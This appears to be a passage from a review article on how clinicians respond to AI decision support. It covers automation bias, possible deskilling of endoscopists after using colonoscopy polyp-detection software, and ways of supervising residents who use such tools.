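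Most of the evidence fits two explanations: confidence itself may make clinicians less likely to switch, or confident clinicians may simply know more. Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians with higher self-confidence were less susceptible to wrong advice, but those clinicians may also have known more. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment were less confident than their seniors, and probably less accurate without help. Even a comparison limited to correct answers would not fully separate the two explanations, because correct answers given with low confidence include more lucky guesses.

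Feeling sure may itself affect what clinicians do. The more confident the American internists were, the fewer additional tests they requested, even though their confidence hardly reflected how hard the cases were. But they received no advice, and their requests for tests don't show whether confidence would have affected their willingness to accept it.

An experiment could separate the explanations by changing clinicians' confidence without changing their knowledge. Researchers could randomly give half the clinicians easy practice cases and the other half hard ones, without telling them the answers. Those given easy cases would probably feel more confident on the next set. If they then rejected more advice than the other group, both right and wrong, and the two groups were equally accurate without advice, confidence itself would be the cause.

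Whichever explanation is right, sticking with a confident answer protects patients only if the clinician's confident answers are more accurate than the software. The faculty in Friedman's study felt confident about 40 of every 100 diagnoses, and about 27 of those were right. Suppose they had used software that was right 80% of the time, regardless of whether their own diagnosis was right. If they had rejected its advice whenever they felt confident, they would have avoided about five harmful switches but missed about ten corrections. With software that was right only 60% of the time, they would have avoided about 11 harmful switches and missed about eight corrections. Tschandl and colleagues' recommendation that confident experts ignore the AI would therefore have reduced these doctors' errors with the weaker software but increased them with the better one.

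## Does AI polyp detection help novice endoscopists, and does it erode experts' skill?

Much of the protection that studies attribute to experience may come from clinicians' unaided accuracy, and they might lose some of that accuracy after working with software for long enough. Such a decline in unaided performance is called deskilling. Several colonoscopy studies have looked for it by measuring doctors' performance with and without polyp-detection software.

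During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining, mostly while pulling the tube back out. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer over five to ten years. Computer-aided detection (CADe) draws a box around anything on the live video that looks like a polyp. It can only mark what the camera shows, so the endoscopist still has to look behind every fold. A single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas and about 9% of advanced adenomas, which are larger or look more dangerous under the microscope, according to figures cited in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025).

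The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Guidelines set a minimum of 25%. A low rate matters to patients because a missed adenoma can become cancer. In their review, *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that each additional percentage point in the detection rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer after a colonoscopy that found no cancer. About one patient in 1,000 develops such a cancer each year.

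### Who finds more with the software on

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* (Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues, 2025) compared 335 colonoscopies that endoscopists at an Austrian hospital performed using CADe in 2020 to 356 from 2017 and 2018, before the hospital had it.

| | Trainees | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies in career | Under 500 | 500–1,000 | Over 2,000 |
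| Endoscopists using CADe | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Detection rate without CADe | 21.5% | 36.8% | 33.3% |
| Detection rate with CADe | 42.9% | 41.3% | 39.8% |
| Difference | 21.4 points | 4.5 points | 6.5 points |

Trainees found adenomas twice as often with CADe and caught up with the experts. But they performed only about 50 of the colonoscopies with CADe, and by a rough calculation the difference between their gain and the experts' could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15). Also, 15.2% of patients in the CADe group had come to have a known polyp removed, compared with a recorded 6.5% in the earlier group. An endoscopist needs little help to find a known polyp, so some of the apparent benefit probably did not come from the software.

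Other studies differ on who gains. In a Danish trial that Zhang and colleagues describe, endoscopists who had done at least 1,000 colonoscopies raised their detection rate from 47.3% to 59.9% with CADe, while less experienced ones did not improve significantly. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* found a large gain among trainees (27.2% to 51.5%) but almost none among endoscopists with low detection rates (19.3% to 20%). The low-detecting group contained only two people, but the result would make sense if they were not exposing enough of the bowel lining for the software to examine.

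The extra adenomas are also mostly tiny. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers about 17,600 colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate was 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without, but AI did not increase the number of advanced adenomas found. Puig and Pellisé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, describe two randomised trials with the same pattern in people whose stool test had detected blood.

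Henry and East (2026), in the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that the detection rate predicts later cancer because it reflects how carefully an endoscopist inspects the bowel. Software that adds tiny adenomas could raise the rate without making anyone more careful, which would weaken the link between detection and cancer prevention. An American analysis of health records did find that the rate of later cancers was nearly half as high with AI, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026). But it compared AI-assisted colonoscopy with earlier practice, and other things may have improved over the same period.

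### Wrong opinions about polyps

Detection rates don't show how endoscopists respond when the software is wrong. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, using software that both finds and classifies polyps. Ten experts and 11 novices watched 504 video clips of polyps and other growths and judged whether each growth was an adenoma. At least two weeks later, they judged the same clips again with the AI's opinion on screen.

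The AI's opinion multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48 when it was right and by 0.54 when it was wrong. On clips the AI got right, an endoscopist who would have been correct 70% of the time without it would therefore reach about 89%. On clips it got wrong, an endoscopist who would have been correct 60% of the time would fall to about 45%. Endoscopists were more likely to accept good advice than bad.

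They did this by weighing their own confidence against how reliable the AI seemed on that clip. Reverberi and colleagues had predicted that novices would gain more, but these odds ratios pool both groups, so they don't show whether experts were harder to mislead. Everyone saw the AI in the second session, so practice may have increased the apparent benefit and hidden some of the harm.

Endoscopists can weigh an opinion about a polyp they can already see, but if the software fails to mark a polyp, they have to find it themselves.

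### A fall in detection in Poland

The main evidence that CADe weakens this search comes from four Polish centres that introduced it in late 2021. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used data from a trial in which the software turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before CADe arrived with those from the software-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after CADe arrived, to give endoscopists time to get used to it.

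The 19 endoscopists had 27.6 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the software, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before it was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

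If the usual link between adenoma detection and cancer held, a six-point fall in the detection rate would mean roughly a 20% higher risk of cancer after a clear colonoscopy, or about two more cases a year per 10,000 patients. The link may not hold here, because the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change (0.062 before and 0.063 after). The endoscopists seem to have missed mainly less dangerous adenomas.

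The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected. Their study can't show whether novices would have done worse, because it included none. A journal editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, wrongly states that the fall was largest among less experienced endoscopists.

### Other explanations for the fall

The biggest difficulty is that the centres' work changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with CADe.

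The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Detection varied with age, from 14.8% of patients under 60 to 35.6% of those aged 60 or over. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but more than a third of cases had no recorded reason for the colonoscopy, so the patients could still have differed in other ways. The endoscopists may also have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long it took to withdraw the colonoscope, which is when endoscopists do most of the searching.

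Even with the software on, endoscopists in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, although that difference could be due to chance. An earlier trial of the same software had found a relative gain of about 20%, which would have raised the 28.4% to around 34%. A change in patients or pace would explain why detection was low both with and without the software, as would a general loss of attention that the software only partly made up for.

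Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that if using CADe makes endoscopists worse when they work without it, trials that switch between aided and unaided colonoscopy will exaggerate its benefit, because the comparison group no longer represents ordinary unaided practice. That would be an important flaw, but the Polish figures are weak support for it because the change in patients could also explain them.

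Regression to the mean could also explain the decline, as the researchers note. The two centres with the highest initial adenoma detection rates, 39.7% and 29.4%, fell by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points. The published counts imply that the other two, which started at 22.9% and 21.7%, fell by only 3.8 and 0.8 points. Luck could produce this difference, but it doesn't easily explain why all four fell. If the two higher rates had been lucky, the two lower ones had probably been unlucky and should have risen. A floor effect could also explain the smaller falls, since centres with lower rates had less room to fall.

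A few endoscopists also had a large influence on the result. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. By a rough calculation, the women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, although they performed about a quarter of the later colonoscopies. There is no obvious reason why CADe would affect women more, so the cause may be something particular to these five or to their centres.

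### Lost skill or less attention

If CADe did cause the fall, it probably changed how the endoscopists searched rather than making them forget what an adenoma looks like. The analysis includes only about 39 colonoscopies with CADe per endoscopist, and each had already performed more than 2,000 without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when they had to work without CADe, and cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes moved less over the screen when CADe was on.

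In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the bowel lining. That could benefit patients while the software works, but it leaves them worse off when the software is off or misses something. The Polish data show no sign of a compensating benefit, though the researchers didn't measure how well the endoscopists exposed the lining.

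In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Experienced endoscopists in Norway

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested for lasting effects of CADe by following 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after its use. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000.

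The experienced endoscopists' detection rate hardly changed. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before CADe, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The table compares their unaided results with the Polish ones.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided colonoscopies before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma or cancer of any size, confirmed in the laboratory | A polyp of at least 5 mm, as judged by the endoscopist |
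| Average colonoscopies with CADe per endoscopist | About 39, excluding the familiarisation period | About 181 |
| When the "after" colonoscopies took place | On days without CADe, while still using it on others | After CADe had gone |
| Detection before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The confidence intervals for the odds ratios overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a true fall of roughly two to five percentage points would fit both sets of data. A rough test of the difference between the odds ratios gives p ≈ 0.07. If differences between endoscopists are ignored, the Norwegian trial had nearly a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall among the experienced group, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a three-point fall.

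The trial may also not have counted the kind of adenoma that the Polish endoscopists missed. The extra polyps found with CADe are mostly smaller than 5 mm, and endoscopists who come to depend on it may stop noticing polyps that small when they work without it. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm. It does include serrated polyps, which are flatter and can also turn into cancer. The Polish detection rate mostly left those out.

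Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish endoscopists were still using CADe every few days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of attention may have worn off. This fits the idea that CADe changes how endoscopists search more than what they know. Heavier use doesn't explain the difference, since the Norwegians had used CADe far more but changed less.

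### What the Norwegian novices kept

The seven less experienced endoscopists' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while the software was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of a detection were 43% higher (95% confidence interval 11% to 84%).

Allowing for who performed the colonoscopies, Pedersen and colleagues found practically no change in the novices' detection rate between the periods before and after they used CADe (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Their unadjusted rate afterwards was 36.3%, which looks as if they kept about half of the gain. But three of the seven performed only 56 colonoscopies between them in this phase, and all three had started with below-average detection rates, so the others counted for more in the average. If every novice had returned to their own starting rate, the group's average would still have been about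 35.8%.

Even this figure may hide a small decline, because it isn't adjusted for changes in the patients. In the last phase, the novices' patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Endoscopists in this trial found polyps more often in older patients and less often in those with the disease, so these changes should have raised the novices' detection rate. The novices also had about 17 more months of practice by then. The trial shows that CADe helped them while it was on, but it can't rule out modest learning or modest deskilling.

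The novices found polyps more often than the experienced endoscopists in all three phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the novices inspected the bowel more carefully or overestimated polyp size. In Poland, too, years since medical school did not predict better detection. Detection rates varied far more between individuals, ranging from 11.6% to 37.3% before CADe among the six experienced Norwegians. The number of procedures performed is therefore a poor proxy for unaided accuracy in colonoscopy, as years in practice can be in radiology.

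### Three years of use in Japan

A longer Japanese study grouped endoscopists by detection rate rather than experience. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that installed CADe in half its endoscopy rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, half with CADe and half without, in patients matched by characteristics.

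In the rooms without CADe, endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before CADe was introduced improved. Those who had started below 25% did not change significantly. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because it would have made the high detectors look worse and the low detectors look better. But no group of endoscopists worked without CADe throughout, so the high detectors might have improved even if it had never been introduced. The study also excluded colonoscopies by novices.

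Henry and East noticed that endoscopists had found more cancers without CADe, and suggested that the software may distract them with trivial polyps. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 cancers without CADe and 16 with it. These cancers averaged 20.6 mm across. Experienced endoscopists would rarely overlook something that size because of a box elsewhere on the screen, so the patients probably differed in ways that the matching didn't capture. The result is still worth checking in a randomised trial, because being distracted from a serious finding would matter much more than missing a few tiny adenomas.

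### Trainees who learned with the software

All of these endoscopists had learned at least the basics without AI. Orzeszko and colleagues studied six new endoscopists in Poland who had just completed at least 500 supervised training colonoscopies, three with CADe and three without. They then compared each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without CADe.

Doctors trained with CADe found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for doctors trained without it. The difference was larger for serrated polyps (12.5% versus 7.1%), which are harder to see. The CADe group spent about a minute longer withdrawing the tube, but this figure was missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught these doctors to inspect the bowel more closely.

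This result is less certain than 6,000 colonoscopies would suggest, because the study compares only three novices with three others and did not randomize their training. Detection rates vary widely between novices. If these six varied as much as the Norwegian novices did before CADe, two groups of three would differ by five percentage points or more about a third of the time by chance. One unusually careful doctor in the CADe group could account for much of the difference.

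If the benefit is real, the amount and timing of exposure might explain why the Norwegian novices showed no lasting gain. They used CADe for about 93 colonoscopies each, after learning the basics, while the Polish trainees may have used it for 500 or more from the start.

### Whether experience with AI will protect as earlier experience did

None of the experts in these studies had used CADe throughout their careers. The Polish endoscopists had spent decades learning to search without help, so their results show at most what happens when people with an established skill start using CADe. A doctor who has performed 2,000 colonoscopies with CADe will have the same experience by procedure count, but may have had much less practice at finding polyps without help.

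Like experience in radiology, experience with AI will probably protect endoscopists better against false alarms than against misses, because they get quick feedback whenever they check an area the software has marked. When both the software and the endoscopist miss a polyp, nothing on the screen or in the patient's record shows the mistake, perhaps for years. Endoscopists who work without AI don't learn of their misses either, but they have to search the whole picture every time. Whether doctors who train with CADe keep searching the whole picture probably matters more than how many colonoscopies they perform.

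The results for trainees are compatible with CADe building that habit, weakening it or leaving it alone, so years of work with AI may not protect clinicians as well as the same number of years without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it off, which is relevant to how residents learn. Unaided detection rates would show whether doctors can still find polyps alone. Researchers would have to test doctors on cases where the software misses polyps to find out whether they notice them while it is running, as the Nottingham group did with missed cases in mammography.

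## How should residents who use decision tools be supervised?

A resident's correct answer is weaker evidence of competence if the software gave the same answer first. Suppose the software is right on 85% of cases. A resident who always copies it will be right on 85%, while a colleague who ignores it and is right on 80% will look slightly worse. A supervisor who sees only final answers might give more independence to the first resident, who may be unable to do the job without the software.

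A wrong suggestion that misleads a resident may also sway the supervisor. Suppose a resident has accepted 50 wrong suggestions. A supervisor who would get 90% of those cases right without seeing the suggestions would catch 45 of the errors. If the supervisor saw the suggestions too, and gave up 47% of correct answers as the most experienced doctors did in Hedman and colleagues' otitis study, they would catch only about 24. The resident's agreement could sway the supervisor further, because it looks like a second opinion.

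### Right category, wrong plan

Checking only part of a resident's answer can also miss the error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 breast-imaging cases with the findings described in words. ChatGPT generated the cases, and two radiologists checked them and agreed on the right answers. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was right in half of the readings and wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points in the other half. Residents chose a BI-RADS category and a plan, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

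| | Years 1–3 | Years 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10 | 10 |
| Right category when the estimate was right | 57.3% | 88.0% |
| Right category when the estimate was wrong | 38.7% | 85.3% |
| Right plan when the estimate was right | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| Right plan when the estimate was wrong | 45.3% | 89.3% |
| Median confidence in wrong estimates (out of 5) | 3 | 1 |

The most dangerous errors were on cancers. Junior residents chose the right plan in 23 of 25 readings when the tool's estimate was right, but in only 12 of 25 when it was too low.

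Residents of either level chose the right category despite a wrong estimate in 93 readings, but in about 18 of these (19.4%) their plan still followed the estimate. A supervisor who checked only the category would therefore have missed about 18 of the 49 wrong plans that residents chose after wrong estimates. Comparing the category with the plan would catch many of those 18, because the two normally go together. For example, a recommendation for annual screening contradicts a category 4 rating.

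At least one of the published figures must be wrong, however. The researchers report that the opposite mismatch, a right plan with a wrong category, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. But after wrong estimates, residents chose the right plan 101 times and the right category 93 times. If 18 of the right categories came with a wrong plan, at least 26 of the right plans must have come with a wrong category, which is 17% of the 150 readings. The researchers also say the residents changed their plans, but nobody recorded what residents planned without an estimate, so some of the 18 plans might have been wrong anyway. The 2009 ECG experiment gives some independent support for the pattern, since a false report changed the treatment residents recommended without significantly changing how they read the tracing.

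The senior residents' resistance is hard to attribute to years of training alone, because all of them had also completed a breast-imaging rotation. The test may also have suited them unusually well. The cases described the findings in words, so knowing the BI-RADS vocabulary was much of what a resident needed to assess them. Half of the estimates were badly wrong, which gave an alert resident good reason to ignore them all. The same residents might be less suspicious of software that is right 95% of the time.

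### A 20-hour course in AI

Teaching doctors to judge AI output is an obvious remedy, but the best-known trial of doctors with such training can't show whether it works, because it had no untrained group. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

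*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. The patient had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test that the physicians had never seen.

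Physicians who received advice containing errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received advice without errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

Only three of the six cases contained an error, so the average understates the effect. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 23 points on the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

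The trial shows that flawed advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course, but it had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped. The course would have helped a great deal if untrained physicians scored 60% with the same flawed advice, but not at all if they scored 73%. The trial also had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the missing benefit of right advice. Sánchez classes the finding as a "signal", a label for evidence from a single study or from a design that lacks a necessary comparison.

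### Measures that researchers have tested

Having clinicians record their own answer before they see the advice is the measure with the most direct evidence, but it has not clearly made them more accurate. Bihorac describes an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording a judgement first did not improve the physicians' overall accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that physicians who saw the software's explanation first deferred more, but accuracy ended up almost the same in both orders.

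Asking for the resident's first answer also lets a supervisor see what the resident can do alone and which answers the resident later changed. This information is useful even if the procedure never improves a diagnosis, and Fogliato and colleagues found that making a provisional decision did not lengthen the task.

The software should hide its advice until the resident has entered an answer, because a resident in a hurry could otherwise read the advice before filling in the "first" answer. According to Bihorac, Brode asks developers in a recent review to build in time for this step. It can't work on live colonoscopy video, where there is no moment to record an answer. The nearest equivalent is a session with the software off.

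Residents who use a chatbot should also avoid telling it their first answer. Bihorac cites an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft. When physicians entered their three diagnoses first, the AI's answer included all three 48% of the time. When the AI answered first, the two lists shared all three diagnoses only 3% of the time. A resident who types in a list and gets it back may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

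Evidence for regular unaided work as a teaching method is weaker than one might expect. Bihorac describes a trial by Fan and colleagues in which fourth-year medical students in China worked with an AI that gave answers, an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning, or no AI. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, the students tried to diagnose one difficult case. Of those who had started with the questions alone, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI.

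This result comes from a single case, and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students. The gap between 14.4% and 9% could easily be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that students learned more from struggling alone than from being given the answer. If the result holds for residents, they will learn more from unaided sessions when a supervisor asks about the finding they overlooked.

Supervisors can also measure residents' skill by their unaided work, but this is slow in ordinary practice. The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether unaided detection falls after doctors use AI, and a supervisor could hardly settle the question for one trainee. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland, a department would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the software was introduced and as many afterwards. Recorded cases with known answers would reveal an individual's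 weaknesses much sooner, because the supervisor can choose cases that all contain something to find.

### Measures recommended without a trial

Much of the other advice on supervision is plausible but untested. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them.

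Residents could practise on cases with planted errors. In *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026) suggest simulations in which the AI and the endoscopist disagree. Hayden and colleagues piloted a related exercise with second-year medical students, who heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then worked with a chatbot built into a web application. The pilot shows that a medical school can run such an exercise, but it doesn't show that students become harder to mislead afterwards.

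Practising on planted errors could also replace over-reliance with under-reliance. People who have watched software make mistakes tend to disregard it later, even when it is right, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. Supervisors could reduce this risk by including plenty of correct suggestions and telling residents that the exercise contains more errors than the real software makes. A proper trial would retest residents some weeks later, on new cases with both right and wrong advice, and compare them with residents who had practised without planted errors.

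Reviewing the cases where a resident changed their answer after using the tool would make good use of a supervisor's limited time. In Cîrlig and colleagues' mammography study, only a tenth of the readings changed category, and more than a third of those changes were for the worse.

But this review would miss every case in which the resident and the software made the same mistake from the start. It would also miss correct advice that the resident rejected, so supervisors should look at rejected advice too. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues mention a recommendation that clinicians justify their decision whenever they override the AI. On its own, that rule makes rejecting advice more work than accepting it, and may encourage the deference it is meant to prevent. Also asking for a reason whenever the resident adopts the AI's answer over their own would make the effort more equal.

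The evidence for reviewing hard cases more closely is also indirect. Clinicians probably give up correct answers more readily when a case is hard, but the breast-imaging simulation could not confirm this. The odds of following a wrong estimate were about twice as high for intermediate cases as for cancers, but the confidence interval (0.81 to 5.04) included no difference. The accuracy of junior residents' plans fell by 44 points on the cancers and by 24 points on the intermediate cases. A supervisor who reviewed only the intermediate cases would have missed the errors on cancers, which were the most dangerous.

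Supervisors also can't rely on residents to say which cases were hard, since misleading explanations made Teng and colleagues' students as confident as correct explanations did. It would be safer for supervisors to list in advance the kinds of case that residents often get wrong without help, and to review those along with a random sample of the rest.

### What current guidance asks for

The most influential guidance so far is *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review by Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They warn of deskilling, of "never-skilling", in which trainees never acquire an essential skill, and of "mis-skilling", in which AI errors teach them bad habits. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model.

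Their main proposal is a structured conversation called DEFT-AI, for use when a trainee has consulted AI. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a presentation for clinical teachers, sets out the steps:

1. Diagnosis: ask for the trainee's own reasoning and what they asked the AI.
2. Evidence: ask what supports and contradicts the diagnosis, and whether the trainee read the sources the AI cited.
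3. Feedback: ask where the trainee's reasoning differed from the AI's, and which was right.
4. Teaching: teach clinical reasoning and the use of AI together.
5. AI recommendation: advise the trainee on using AI safely.

According to Medical Brief, the framework draws on more than 70 earlier publications. That is a reasonable basis for a proposal, but it doesn't show that trainees who have these conversations make fewer harmful switches. A handout from the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma & Immunology (AAAAI, 2026) already tells teachers to use DEFT-AI with fellows (doctors in subspecialty training).

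The conversation's weakness is that it takes place after the trainee has seen the AI's answer, and someone who has just read a fluent argument for a diagnosis can repeat it as their own reasoning. The first step would work better if the supervisor also had the answer the trainee recorded before seeing the AI's.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for doctors who use AI. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, set out six statements, each with at least 90% agreement among the experts who voted. Endoscopists should:

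- have basic competence in standard endoscopy
- understand the basic concepts of AI
- have access to practical training with approved systems
- know about biases such as automation bias and algorithm aversion
- learn not to rely exclusively on AI
- monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after a system's introduction

These statements are expert opinion, because the group found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence. They found no studies, in endoscopy or beyond, of training to improve how people interact with AI. They suggest that departments might need to go without the software for a period to see how it has affected doctors' own ability, and might withdraw it if it does harm.

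The curriculum makes no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI or learn the basics first. Its requirement for basic competence seems to favour delaying AI, but Mori and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for it. Lei and colleagues note that endoscopists who trained with CADe had higher detection rates, though that evidence comes from only six doctors. They would rather define the skills trainees need for working with AI than withhold AI from them.

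In the United States, new rules for residency programmes are still in draft. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits the programmes, posted a major revision on 8 September 2026 and invited comments until 23 October. It proposed that the revision take effect on 1 July 2028 (ACGME, 2026).

ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) would require programmes to teach residents to use health system resources, including "existing and emerging technologies (e.g., artificial intelligence)", and to assess whether they can. It would also give residents ready access to "decision support materials", where the current rule refers to reference material. Faculty would still have to observe residents directly during each rotation, and programmes would need a plan for "structured growth toward autonomous practice".

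The rules on observation and assessment don't specify whether the resident should be using AI at the time. A programme could apparently comply by only watching residents who have the software on throughout. Supervisors can tell little about a resident's own ability from final answers, so it would be useful to also require some observation without AI.

### Whether seniority qualifies someone to supervise

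Seniority alone is a poor qualification for catching errors caused by software. Wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, and the experienced Nottingham readers missed many cancers that the software had not marked. A similarly experienced supervisor who sees the same software output as the resident could easily miss the same cancer.

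Senior doctors may also have less experience with AI than the residents they supervise. UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025) acknowledges that this will often be the case and that teachers will need to learn alongside their learners. But the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial showed that being good with AI is different from noticing when it is wrong, and residents still need someone who can judge the case itself.

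The best evidence that a supervisor can catch errors is their recent accuracy on the task without the tool. A department could measure this with the same test cases it gives residents, and some consultants would probably do worse than expected. A consultant who seldom reads mammograms may catch fewer errors than a fifth-year resident who has just finished a breast rotation, although the consultant might still be better at deciding what to do for the patient.

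An accurate supervisor also needs to look at the case before seeing either the software's output or the resident's answer. Few would have time to do this for every patient, but they could do it for a random sample and for cases where the resident's first answer and the software disagreed. In colonoscopy, where supervisor and trainee watch the same video, the supervisor could use a second monitor that doesn't show the software's boxes.
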